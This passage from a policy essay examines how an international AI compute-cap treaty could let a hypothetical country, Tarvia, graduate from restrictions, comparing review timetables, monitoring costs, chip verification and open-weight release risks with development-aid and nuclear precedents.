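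That is a long time in AI. According to Belfield, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, which was released only four years earlier. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) reports that cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download, have often matched expensive private ones in less than a year. Tarvia's companies might spend most of the wait using foreign models far stronger than any they could legally train.

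The cap would also weaken as algorithms improved. If they became twice as efficient each year, a training run of 10^25 operations in 2033 would achieve as much as one 64 times larger in 2027. Tarvia could then build a much more dangerous model without leaving the lower tier, and its inspection results from 2030 would describe safeguards for older systems.

The agreement itself might not last that long. Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the term by two years or end the agreement. A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. If following the rules took Tarvia six years and withdrawing took four months, its government might try to claim that its circumstances were extraordinary.

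*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives another reason to doubt three-yearly reviews. It models two rival countries that agree to pause AI development. The follower starts six months behind, but if it cheated while the leader stayed paused, it would need 12 months to catch up, because it could no longer learn much from the leader as the gap closed. The leader therefore has up to a year to detect cheating and respond.

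But both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause, and Gan assumes it doubles every six months. After two years, a follower that secretly restarted would need only 5.7 months to catch up. Deterring a secret restart would therefore require more intensive monitoring, which would cost more. In Gan's main example, after 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than a country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, still short of a three-year review. Doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

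Gan's figures depend on assumed costs and benefits, and the model has two rival countries rather than a system of tiers, so it can't establish that yearly reviews are the right frequency. It does show how an agreement could fail between two reviews even if neither country had visibly moved ahead.

The table compares the LDC-style timetable with one that has yearly reviews and gives Tarvia more rights at each stage. The second timetable is an inference from the evidence, and the numbers are only examples.

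| Date | LDC-style rule | Yearly reviews and staged rights |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | First pass, no change | First pass, cap rises to 3 × 10^25 |
| 2028 | No review | Second pass, cap rises to 10^26 |
| 2029 | No review | Third pass, cap ends |
| 2030 | Second pass, preparation starts | Yearly monitoring |
| 2033–2035 | Cap ends | Yearly monitoring |

Under the yearly timetable, Tarvia would leave the cap two years after its first pass. The agency might have to lower the intermediate caps as algorithms improved. If a surprise exercise in 2028 showed that the regulator couldn't stop a test run, Tarvia would stay at 3 × 10^25 and could apply again after six months. Unlike Zambia, it would not have to start again. If thieves stole a model from a badly guarded data centre, inspectors could restore the original cap immediately and hear the government's defence afterwards.

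The subsidy would follow its own timetable. Suppose it is worth $90 million a year, and Tarvia passes the ability-to-pay test in 2028 and 2029. The subsidy could fall to $60 million in 2030, $30 million in 2031 and nothing in 2032. Tarvia would be free to train large models while still receiving some help, so its government would have no reason to deliberately fail the safeguards inspection to keep the subsidy.

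Inspecting every year takes many more qualified inspectors than inspecting every three years, and building an inspectorate takes time. Belfield notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed on its model inspection rules about 13 years after its founding. An AI agency that took that long would be too late to help Tarvia.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI capability is easier to hide than national income, which development officials can at least look up in published figures. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the facilities housing just 15 per cent of the total. Hidden sites become harder to find as a treaty's threshold falls, because small data centres look like ordinary buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that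 inspectors would struggle with well-concealed sites and with training spread across many small clusters.

A treaty can require a state that wants to be freed from restrictions to prove that it qualifies. The state would have to account for its chips and open its data centres to inspectors, and it would stay in the lower tier if it couldn't. This is an advantage over aid, where a government near the threshold gains by concealing its success. But the requirement wouldn't catch a state that showed inspectors one well-run data centre and hid another. Concealment is an even bigger problem for duties triggered by capability, because a state gains by looking weak.

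A more serious difference is that leaving IDA too early mainly harms the graduate, while a state freed from AI restrictions too early could release a system that harms people everywhere. This justifies a stricter test and smaller first steps, but not restricting a qualified state indefinitely, because Finke is probably right that an agreement that takes too much sovereignty from its members makes violations more likely. A state that cheats or withdraws may escape inspection altogether. We don't know how these dangers compare, and we can't find out from experience with aid.

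The EU can restore a tariff preference, but some mistakes with AI can't be undone, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights, the numbers needed to run it, eleven days later. The paper points out that what a small hospital or a national laboratory can run also depends on its memory and chips. Publication therefore doesn't give everyone the same capability, but those who can run the model will keep it.

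An agreement could grant the most reversible rights first. It might let Tarvia train larger models, and then sell access to them from its own data centres, where inspectors could have the service switched off. Permission to publish weights would come last, after the cap had ended. This order is an inference, and restrictions on publishing could leave fewer models for countries that can't afford to train their own. Stauffacher wants development banks to fund open models for these countries as a public good.

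The remaining objection is that sorting states into tiers is unjust, however good the exit is. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) warns that a club of advanced states could create or deepen global divisions. It notes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an early American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Belfield concedes that critics could make a similar complaint about the Secure Chips Agreement. Stauffacher writes that 118 countries belong to none of the major international AI governance initiatives, and that most nations will reject binding rules if the leaders seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them".

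Stauffacher proposes negotiating access to AI together with the restrictions. The access would have to be funded and early, because many people in developing countries think the nuclear powers shared too little of the peaceful technology they promised. Such access would make the lower tier more bearable, and a working exit would make it temporary, but the states that drew the line would still have started above it. Those states could answer more of the complaint by submitting to the same inspections on the same timetable. If the United States or China refused an inspection that Tarvia had to pass, Tarvia would have good reason to call the system unfair.
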